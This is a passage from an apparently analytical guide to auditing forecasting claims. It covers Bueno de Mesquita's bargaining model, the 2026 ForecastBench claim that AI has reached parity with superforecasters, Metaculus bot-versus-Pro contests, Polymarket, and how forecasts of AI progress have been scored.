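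The new model was clearly better than the old one, but its advantage over the plain average is less certain. On the nine issues with full data, its average error was 2.9 points lower. Both methods' errors varied by eight to ten points from issue to issue, so luck could easily explain the gap. Across all 162 issues, the new model and the plain average did about equally well. Bueno de Mesquita cites a different bargaining model, by Gerald Schneider and colleagues, that did better than both, with an average error of 19.5.

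Nobody had estimated resolve for the 162 issues, so Bueno de Mesquita gave every government a score of 50. He argues that this handicapped his model, and when he did the same on the nine issues, its average error rose from 8.9 to 22.2. The plain average's error on those issues was only 11.8, so the new model's good result there depended on the resolve estimates, which the plain average did not use. A fair test would compare the model with an average that also uses them, for example by giving more weight to governments that refuse to compromise.

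He also found that the new model predicted outcomes better than the average did on the issues most likely to involve hard bargaining, such as the 37 with no existing policy to fall back on. He had sensible theoretical reasons for choosing these groups of issues, but he chose them after Achen had published the disappointing overall result. The outcomes were also already known, so this was a backtest.

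In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita tested the new model against another simple rule, that nothing will change. Using only data from 1980, the model forecast a democracy score from 0 to 100 for about 100 countries in each year through 2008.

| Period | Average error of the new model | Average error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

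He concedes that the model did worse in the first decade, and explains that it had predicted the changes too early. Its later advantage is substantial. But "no change" was a weak baseline for a period in which many dictatorships fell, and the inputs already favored democracy. He measured influence by the size of each country's economy, and most of the richest countries were democracies. The weighted average of the 1980 positions, calculated from the data in his appendix, is about 72. A forecast that simply moved every country a little closer to 72 each year would also have shown most dictatorships becoming more democratic.

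The same article reports that the model correctly predicted whether a country's score would change in 90 of 98 cases. Predicting change every time would have been right in 72. The model predicted no change for 22 countries. In the appendix, exactly 22 countries started as full democracies, with the top score of 100, and under his theory such countries should stay as they are. If these are the same 22, anyone could have matched the model by predicting no change for full democracies and change for every other country.

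None of this shows that the new model is bad. Bueno de Mesquita compared it with rivals and published the errors, including those that count against him. Few people who sell forecasts do this. He also agrees with Tetlock that more tests are needed "in blind test settings".

### A procedure for any closed model

An auditor can run five kinds of test without seeing the code.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
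|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecasts | Whether the experts, the program and the person running it forecast well together | Which of them deserves the credit |
| A simple rival with the same inputs | Whether the program adds anything to what the experts said | Whether a stronger rival would beat it |
| Shuffled inputs | Whether a particular input makes the forecasts more accurate | Why it does or doesn't |
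| Altered inputs | How far an ordinary mistake by an expert could move the forecast | Whether the forecast is right |
| Repeated runs | Whether the same facts always lead to the same forecast | Whether a consistent forecast is accurate |

A secret model can be tested with sealed forecasts. A third party chooses the issues, then collects and records the experts' numbers before anyone runs the program. It either runs a frozen copy of the program itself or sends the numbers to the developer with a deadline. It keeps the forecasts sealed until the outcomes are known, and someone else grades them. If possible, a trained outsider should also run the program on the same issues. If the outsider's forecasts are worse than the developer's, some of the accuracy comes from the developer's own skill, which a customer can't buy with the software.

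Bueno de Mesquita did something similar when he put forecasts in the last two chapters of his 2009 book, *The Predictioneer's Game*. He correctly predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 would fail, which he says went against the mainstream view. But he chose the questions and wrote the first review of the results himself. He invited readers to write their own reviews.

A sealed list also settles which statements count as the model's forecasts. In February 2011 Bueno de Mesquita said in an interview that unrest in the Arab world was unlikely to spread to oil-rich countries such as Libya, where an uprising began that month. His critic counts this against his method on a web page, but does not show that Bueno de Mesquita had run the model on the question.

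The auditor should compare the program with simple rivals that are named in advance and given the same inputs. For a bargaining model, the rivals would be the weighted average, the weighted median, "no change" and the experts' own forecasts. Only the issues on which the program and a rival give different forecasts can show which is better. The new model and the weighted average gave the same forecast on 63 of the 162 European issues, which left 99 for comparing them.

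The planning formula for Brier scores also works here, with g as the standard deviation of the difference between the two methods' errors. If g is 15 points, the auditor needs about 155 issues to detect an average difference of 3 points (6.2 × 15² ÷ 3²). With nine issues, the test would reliably detect only an average difference of about 12 points or more.

To test whether salience matters, the auditor randomly reassigns the salience figures among the actors and keeps everything else the same. The auditor does this a few hundred times for each issue and compares the errors with those from the real figures. If the real figures do no better than most of the shuffled ones, the experts' salience estimates added nothing to the model's accuracy.

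Bueno de Mesquita's European results include a similar check. He ran the new model once with a standard index of voting power and once with all governments equally influential. Using the index made the forecasts worse, raising the average error across the 162 issues from 22.8 points to 25.8. He thinks this is because the European Union treats its members with roughly equal respect. He may be right, but the result is a warning sign whatever the reason.

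**Altered inputs.** Experts' estimates are rough, so the auditor should change each one by a plausible amount and see how far the forecast moves. For example, in 1994 Bueno de Mesquita published the inputs for a dispute over how many years to wait before applying new emission standards to medium-sized cars. Germany and three smaller countries wanted four years, three countries wanted seven, and Britain, France and Italy wanted ten. With the published figures, the weighted median is seven years. If Britain's salience rises from 90 to 95, the median jumps to ten, while the weighted average stays at about 7.4.

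Few experts could tell a salience of 90 from one of 95. A forecast that depends on the difference should come with a wide range, and Bueno de Mesquita often varies the inputs and reports a 95% confidence interval. An auditor can check these intervals without the code by counting how often the outcome falls inside them. If only 70% of outcomes do, the intervals are too narrow. The same test works on models whose code is public, and critics have used it on published AI timeline models.

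**Repeated runs.** The auditor submits some issues twice, the second time with different names for the countries and people. A program that uses only the numbers should give the same answer both times, apart from any deliberate randomness. If the answer changes, someone may be adjusting the forecasts by hand, or the system may be using outside information about the real case. This test is especially useful when the model is an AI system that could recognize a past event.

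The auditor should also have two teams of experts estimate the inputs separately. If the program produces very different forecasts from their estimates, its accuracy depends on which experts the company interviews. This tests the interviewing, the part of Bueno de Mesquita's method that Scholz and colleagues could not reconstruct.

### Contract terms

A company can agree to all five tests and still bury the results, so the auditor needs a contract before the first run. It should say that:

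- the auditor may publish the results whatever they are, including the number of forecasts and every error
- the company may remove clients' names and trade secrets, but not scores, and may delay publication only until a fixed date
- the third party keeps the inputs, the forecasts and a frozen copy of the program, or at least a hash of it
- the company can't withdraw an issue after the experts have submitted their numbers
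- if government work is involved, the agency will release the dates of the forecasts and the grading rules once the events are over

The last term would have made the CIA's 90% far more useful, even if the agency had kept the forecasts themselves secret.

Price can also be an obstacle. At Bueno de Mesquita's minimum fee of $25,000 an issue, a test with 155 issues would cost about $3.9 million. Few customers could pay that, but a company spends very little to run a finished program on numbers that someone else has collected, so a company that is confident in its model could offer those runs for free.

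## Checking claims to match or beat experts and markets

Developers of forecasting models often say that a model matches the best human forecasters or beats the betting markets. To check this, an auditor has to score two forecasters instead of one, and a small difference in their working conditions can decide which comes out ahead. In a fair comparison:

- Both sides answer the same questions, because the side with easier ones will get a better score.
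- Both answer on the same dates. Someone who forecasts ten days later has ten more days of news.
- Both can see the same information, including market prices.
- The auditor scores both in the same way, including any forecasts that one side failed to make.
- The rival competes at full strength. If experts normally work in teams and update often, an expert who works alone and answers once is a weaker rival. If one side's forecasts go through a formula that improves them, the other side's should too.

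The study usually cited to show that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% did not meet the last condition, because only one side's forecasts went through such a formula. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment sets out similar conditions for a contest between people and AI, and adds that it must have "enough questions to matter".

### The parity claim of July 2026

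The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the public test for AI forecasters. On July 16, 2026, it announced its latest results under the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, half "dataset questions" and half "market questions". A program writes the dataset questions from templates, using regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The market questions come from four forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus, and mostly concern one-off events. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because computers have an obvious advantage at looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

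The leading AI system came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards anything irrelevant or old. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. The institute found no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy between the superforecasters and this system, or between the superforecasters and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no named AI entrant had done before. On dataset questions, AI systems had already matched them in May, and by July 17 entries were ahead on a preliminary table.

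The human score is based on the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The institute confirmed to Hatch that none of the newer AI systems answered any of those questions, so the claim depends on how the institute adjusts for question difficulty.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the calculation through the institute's public code. (Dominus is a pseudonym.) For a market question, the institute treats the market's own error as the measure of difficulty:

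Adjusted score = Brier score of the forecaster − Brier score of the market price

On the 57 settled market questions from the human round, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003. The superforecasters' adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, and the minus sign means they beat the market.

This method assumes that beating the market is equally easy on all kinds of question. Dominus found that the average entrant does better relative to the market when the market's forecast is uncertain. But the superforecasters' mix of questions happened not to help them, and correcting for it changed their score by only 0.0006.

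Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well entrants did on them. In a simplified example, an older model scores 0.12 on the questions of 2024 and 0.15 on a later set, so the later set looks 0.03 harder. A new system that scores 0.13 on the later set then has its score adjusted to 0.10. But if the older model did worse because its knowledge was out of date, this adjustment makes the new system look more accurate than it is. The institute limits this error by dropping models from the estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. It also warns that its comparison with the superforecasters "grows less reliable over time".

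To publish the results, the institute adds the average difficulty of all the questions back to each adjusted score and converts the total into a "Brier Index":

Brier Index = (1 − √score) × 100

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50, and one with perfect foresight gets 100. For the superforecasters' market questions in August 2026, the calculation was 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6.

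These figures can mislead when compared across dates. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, behind Cassi's system at 76.6, even though their forecasts hadn't changed. The average difficulty of the question pool had risen by 37%, which lowered the index for any given adjusted score. On April's scale, Cassi's system would have scored about 81.5, so the change in the lead came from a better AI system, not a decline in the superforecasters' accuracy.

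### Why a p-value of 0.41 does not prove equality

The institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None is close to significant at the 5% level.

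A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that the test was too small to tell them apart. With only three questions, almost anyone would be statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster. The auditor should therefore look at the confidence interval for the difference in their scores, which shows how large a gap the test could have missed.

For market questions, the interval can be estimated from Dominus's figures:

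| | Adjusted score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| Difference | −0.005 | about −0.029 to 0.020 |

Cassi's system could be anywhere from 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. Either extreme would be larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market. More AI forecasts won't narrow this interval much, because much of the uncertainty comes from the 57 questions that people answered in 2024. These few questions also weigh heavily in the overall score, in which market and dataset questions count equally.

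To support a claim of parity, an auditor should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. This takes more questions than looking for a difference. If two equally good forecasters answer the same n questions, and their probabilities typically differ by g, an 80% chance of showing that they are within d of each other requires roughly:

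n = 8.6 × g² ÷ d²

If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points, it takes about 860 questions to show that their scores are within 0.01 of each other, or about 215 to show that they are within 0.02.

In its post, the institute qualifies its headline. It notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that the results may change as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. "Likely reached parity" is a reasonable summary if readers take it to mean that the best systems are roughly as accurate as the superforecasters were in 2024.

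### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and owns the trademark on their name, so it would lose business if customers decided a cheap program was just as good. It is also building its own AI forecasting tools. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the institute's post, calls the announcement "clickbait" and makes several objections.

The human forecasts were two years old. The difficulty adjustment can correct for harder questions, but it can't correct for changes in how well superforecasters would do today, when many of them could use AI for research. On the other hand, if markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by 0.02 is harder now than it was then.

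The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment says that discussion and updating are essential to its method, and cites experiments from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. This is a good reason not to say that the AI systems beat the service Good Judgment sells. The argument about updating is weaker, because the AI systems also gave only one forecast for each market question.

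A commenter on an earlier post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, complained that its comparison was unfair in the opposite direction, because it compared single AI models with a crowd's combined forecast. That complaint doesn't apply to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

Good Judgment also argues that some of the market questions are really dataset questions. Its examples are whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record and whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Anyone with the right database can make a good start on either. An auditor could test this by having someone re-sort the questions without seeing the scores, then checking whether the AI systems still lead on the remaining market questions.

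According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters also pointed out that AI developers get many attempts, while the human score comes from a single round. The best AI attempt may therefore owe its rank partly to luck.

The most serious objection comes from Good Judgment, which asks whether the leading systems are forecasting or only repeating the market "with extra steps". ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, taken ten days before the forecasts are due. The institute itself had found that forecasts from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the prices.

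A high correlation doesn't prove copying, because about half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster will agree with the market on those. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So the prices didn't give AI systems an unfair advantage, but they do make it harder to tell how much either group added to the market's forecast.

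### Comparing entrants with a copied price

Dominus tested this in August 2026 by comparing 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, with someone who always repeats the market price. Each entrant had at least 50 settled market questions.

To allow for luck among so many entrants, Dominus applied a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, designed to keep false findings to about 5% of all findings. After the correction, 442 of the 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

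The table shows what this means on the institute's scale.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own AI models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price that entrants saw | 70.9 |
| Repeating the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

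The institute runs these AI models as a baseline. Without the market price, the models did hardly better than someone who always says 50%. They improved enormously when given the price, but would have done better still by submitting that price unchanged. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a score of 68.1 for a model that adds nothing to the market's forecast.

Dominus is anonymous, so nobody can tell whether Dominus has money at stake. But the data and scoring code are public, and Dominus links to the analysis code, so others can repeat the analysis. The formula also reproduces the superforecasters' published score. The analysis still has several weaknesses.

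The test compared entrants with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price they were shown. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older one on the 3,175 questions that had both. Some of the 442 entrants that Dominus says scored worse than the price they were shown may therefore have beaten it. On the published leaderboard, 88% of entries scored no better than the newer price and 75% scored no better than the older one. The institute prefers the newer price because systems with web access can look it up. That is sensible for Cassi's system, but it puts a model without a search tool at a disadvantage.

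**The test had little chance of showing that any entrant beat the market.** Dominus estimated the p-values by redrawing each entrant's questions at random 2,000 times, so the method could not measure a p-value below 0.0005. If only one entrant beats the market, it needs a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass the correction. At least six entrants would therefore have had to beat the market very convincingly before any could pass. Cassi's system would have failed even with more redraws, but "none beat it" means only that the test didn't prove that any entrant had.

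Dominus argues that Cassi's system and the superforecasters don't need the correction for multiple comparisons because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was leading on largely the same forecasts, so its uncorrected p-value of 0.004 still partly reflects the luck involved in being the best among hundreds.

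437 entrants were significantly worse than the market in the uncorrected test and 442 in the corrected test. A correction should not increase the number, so Dominus presumably switched from a two-sided test to a one-sided one, which makes it easier to detect entrants that did worse. It is also unclear whether the 527 include models that never received a price and so could not have copied it.

None of this changes the result for the typical entrant, because most entrants trail the market by too much. But the ForecastBench rounds go back to 2024, and many of the 527 entrants are older or simpler systems, so the total is weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. Cassi's system is a more useful guide to those, and it appears to beat the market by about as much as the superforecasters did.

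Vaticinus Research, a little-known firm, reached a harsher conclusion in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, it found that leading language models added almost no information to the market price, and newer models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The result may not apply to specialized systems such as Cassi's, because the firm finished the paper in June, before the institute's announcement, and the title refers to general-purpose language models.

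An auditor can test for copying more directly by running the system twice on the same new questions, once with the market price and once with all prices blocked, including any it could find by searching. The auditor should also look separately at the questions where the system's forecast differed from the market price. If the market says 60% and the system says 75%, the system's squared error is lower than the market's by about 0.10 if the event happens and higher by about 0.20 if it doesn't. The system scores better than the market on such questions only if the events happen more than 67.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

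### People against bots on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests that meet more of the conditions. It compares AI programs, or "bots", with ten "Pro Forecasters", whom it selects for their record on the site and their clear explanations. Metaculus sells the Pros' services to clients and attracts bot developers to its tournaments, so it has something to gain from either side's success. Hatch stresses that the Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters.

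According to *FutureEval Spring Results* (Wilson, 2026), the spring contest of 2026 worked like this:

1. Metaculus wrote 327 questions for the bots, chose 100 of them at random, with some scheduling limits, and gave those to the Pros as well. One later proved too ambiguous to score, which left 99.
2. The Pros had three days for each question. They could read one another's forecasts and discuss them, but the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.
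3. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes before each question closed.
4. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros had not received, so that a bot couldn't join the team through lucky answers in the contest itself.
5. It combined each team's forecasts in the same way, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

The score for each question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

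Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the true outcome 80% and the bots gave it 79%, the score is about −1.3. If the bots gave it 65% instead, the score is about −21.

The table combines the figures from the spring analysis with those in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

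| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate from the summer's p-value of 0.935. It's wider than the spring interval, so the summer result is weaker evidence of equality even though the teams finished closer together. The two p-values aren't directly comparable, because the spring figure of 0.247 comes from a one-sided test and the summer figure from a two-sided one. On a two-sided test, the spring value would be about 0.49.

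The bots' decline from 2024 to 2025 is probably misleading. Metaculus notes that the 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, while the 2025 seasons also included numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which the Pros tended to have a larger lead. The improvement since then is too large for question types to explain. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bot team's score rose from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.5 in spring 2026.

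The choice of measure affects who seems to be winning. In spring, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average score was nearly even. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

The contests aren't perfectly fair. The bots could use any news that broke in the final 90 minutes, though a Pro could also update until the question closed. The Pros could talk to one another. They may have used AI for research, as many top forecasters do, so their score doesn't measure what people could achieve without it. These differences seem small compared with a two-year gap between human and AI forecasts.

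Metaculus also runs the Cup, which anyone can enter, and its rankings can be quoted selectively. According to Metaculus's own review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a simple bot using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet placed 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup. That puts it in the top 3% of all 1,130 people who took part, but only in the top 61% of the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. A company could truthfully say that the bot beat 97% of human competitors, though most of them had answered too few questions to rank highly.

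### How strong AI forecasters are now

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within a few months. Combining Metaculus's two seasons of 2026, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the bots an average score of about −1 against the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 2. So where the Pros give the true outcome 80%, the bots typically give it between 77% and 82%. Both sides answered these questions while they were still open, so the overblown claims of 2024 are no longer a reason to doubt this result.

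De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he didn't think AI was close to human performance, but that he now does. He argues that an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. One system, for example, read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. He works with Preseen, which built that system, and he describes the bots' recent tournament successes as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

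Only a small group of systems is this strong. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots on Metaculus scored −12 against the Pros, far worse than the best ten. A company's product isn't necessarily as good as a top human forecaster just because it uses AI. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialized systems, and he expected them to match top humans by the end of the year.

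AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the risk of a stock market crash. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed thought the systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters. This matters because customers often want to know what will happen if they choose one policy over another.

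Nobody has yet tested the leading AI systems against a full team of superforecasters on a large set of shared questions. The institute promised a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment worries that a round like the last one would "merely reset the clock", since the human forecasts would start to age again. The institute could avoid this by having people forecast in every round, and it could also let some of them work as a team.

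### Superforecasters against Polymarket

Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, told *60 Minutes* that his prediction market was "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski, who works for Good Judgment, compared Polymarket with Good Judgment's superforecasters on 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks. Both companies benefit from looking accurate, in Polymarket's case by attracting traders and attention.

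For each meeting, he compared the two sides' probabilities that the bank would raise, hold or cut its rate. He included every day on which both had a forecast.

| How he averaged the scores | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,756 daily forecasts | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| Over 25 meetings | 0.102 | 0.126 |

The comparison uses the same questions, dates and scoring, and Karvetski included all the overlapping data. The average over meetings is the better figure because it gives each meeting equal weight, whether it has months of forecasts or only a few weeks.

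But he gives no significance test. The 1,756 forecasts concern only 25 decisions, and a forecaster who is right about a meeting will usually look good on most of the days before it, so the superforecasters' lead on 76% of days could come from a handful of meetings that were forecast on many days. If the two sides' probabilities typically differed by 10 percentage points, luck could shift the average gap over 25 independent meetings by as much as 0.04 in either direction, more than the actual gap of 0.024. The meetings also weren't fully independent, since central banks often raise or cut rates in the same period.

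Karvetski could address much of this by publishing the 25 pairs of scores. If the superforecasters did better at 18 or more of the meetings, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because they would do that well only about 2% of the time if both sides were equally good.

Karvetski also chose a subject on which superforecasters already had a strong record. That is acceptable for testing Coplan's claim that Polymarket is the most accurate source of all, because the claim is false if someone else is reliably better on any important subject. The test would not show that superforecasters are better than Polymarket in general, and Karvetski doesn't claim that they are.

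Good Judgment reports that the Financial Times tested an AI system on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, with precautions against leakage, and that the system did about as well as the market. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s.

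The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but that one success is very weak evidence of accuracy. The 100% forecast had a squared error of zero, and a 92% forecast would have had an error of 0.0064. If the Federal Reserve had left rates alone, the errors would have been 1 and about 0.85. Raising 92% forecasts to 100% improves the average score only if the events fail to happen less than 4% of the time, and an auditor would need a long series of near-certain forecasts to check this.

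## Scoring AI forecasts that have come due

Many of the forecasts people made about AI between 2022 and 2025 have now come due, so an auditor can check them like any others. Some reviewers concluded that forecasters expected too much from AI, and others that they expected far too little. The reviewers disagree mainly because they scored different forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

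Four of them asked how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI actually achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

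Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

These results are compatible because the experts generally expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

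A few questions also have little effect on an average over 38. If we treat the four AI results as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score on them is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. The superforecasters could offset that gap by scoring an average of 0.028 better on the other 34 questions. This is only an illustration, because the institute reports accuracy in standard deviations. A customer who wants forecasts about AI should therefore look at the AI questions separately.

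Four questions are a small sample, though, and all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 by the experts'. If they were so closely linked that one surprise produced them all, the chances could be as high as 2.3% and 8.6%. The superforecasters still look too cautious, but a single mistake may explain all four misses. The Olympiad result was also close, as Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, exactly the cutoff for gold.

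Simple rules were harder to beat than the rival group. Individual participants failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. "No change" would have failed badly on all four AI tests, so its good overall record must come from the other questions.

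An earlier contest had a similar result. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The superforecasters, who worked through the forecasting company Hypermind, were furthest off. Steinhardt's own forecasts and the Metaculus crowd's were the best calibrated. Since both contests included MATH, their results are not entirely independent evidence.

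### Opposite verdicts on the same years

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 24, 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

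| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
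| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and hundreds of other open problems by October |

Todd was more optimistic than most on both tests. Only a quarter of superforecasters had predicted that AI would score at least 60% on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

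Todd started with his own article from March 2025 and the forecasts he made that August on the institute's AI panel. He compared his panel forecasts with those of the other members, then added a survey of AI researchers from December 2024 and the scenario "AI 2027". The institute had written the panel's questions in advance, so he couldn't tailor them to the outcomes, but he did choose which ones to discuss. Most of his examples concern test scores and revenue, and he notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. His verdict of "too slow" therefore applies to AI's capabilities and revenue much more than to its economic effects.

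Todd also scored some forecasts before they were due, which makes a verdict of "too slow" more likely. The best score on a test can only rise, so a forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 is too low as soon as a model scores 33%, but nobody can show that a forecast of 99% is too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too high. Scoring early can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, but an auditor should score the whole set again after December 31.

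AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. Despite the title, the website tracks only 11 forecasts, which it describes as "the loudest public predictions about AI". As of September 4, 2026, it had settled five of them and counted one hit:

- **Hit:** AI will win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet).
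- **Missed:** deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 2016).
- **Missed:** AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).
- **Missed:** AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman of OpenAI).
- **Missed:** AI will write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei of Anthropic).

One hit in five forecasts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 62% for the hit rate, so it would be weak evidence even if the five were a random sample.

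The Ledger usefully publishes a grading rule for each forecast, links to archived evidence and logs its verdicts. But its rule for Hinton's forecast doesn't match what he predicted. Hinton said that deep learning would do *better* than radiologists within five years, while the Ledger's rule is whether the number of radiologists fell. That number rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The rise shows that Hinton gave bad career advice, but a hospital can keep hiring radiologists even if software reads scans better than they do. He was probably wrong about accuracy too, since by 2021 software did better only on some narrow tasks, but an auditor would need evidence other than the number of radiologists to show it.

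Todd's findings and the Ledger's differ less than their headlines suggest. Three of the Ledger's four misses came from heads of AI companies, the only group Todd found too optimistic. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months. The Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a month late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true, so its count can't show how wrong the company leaders were.

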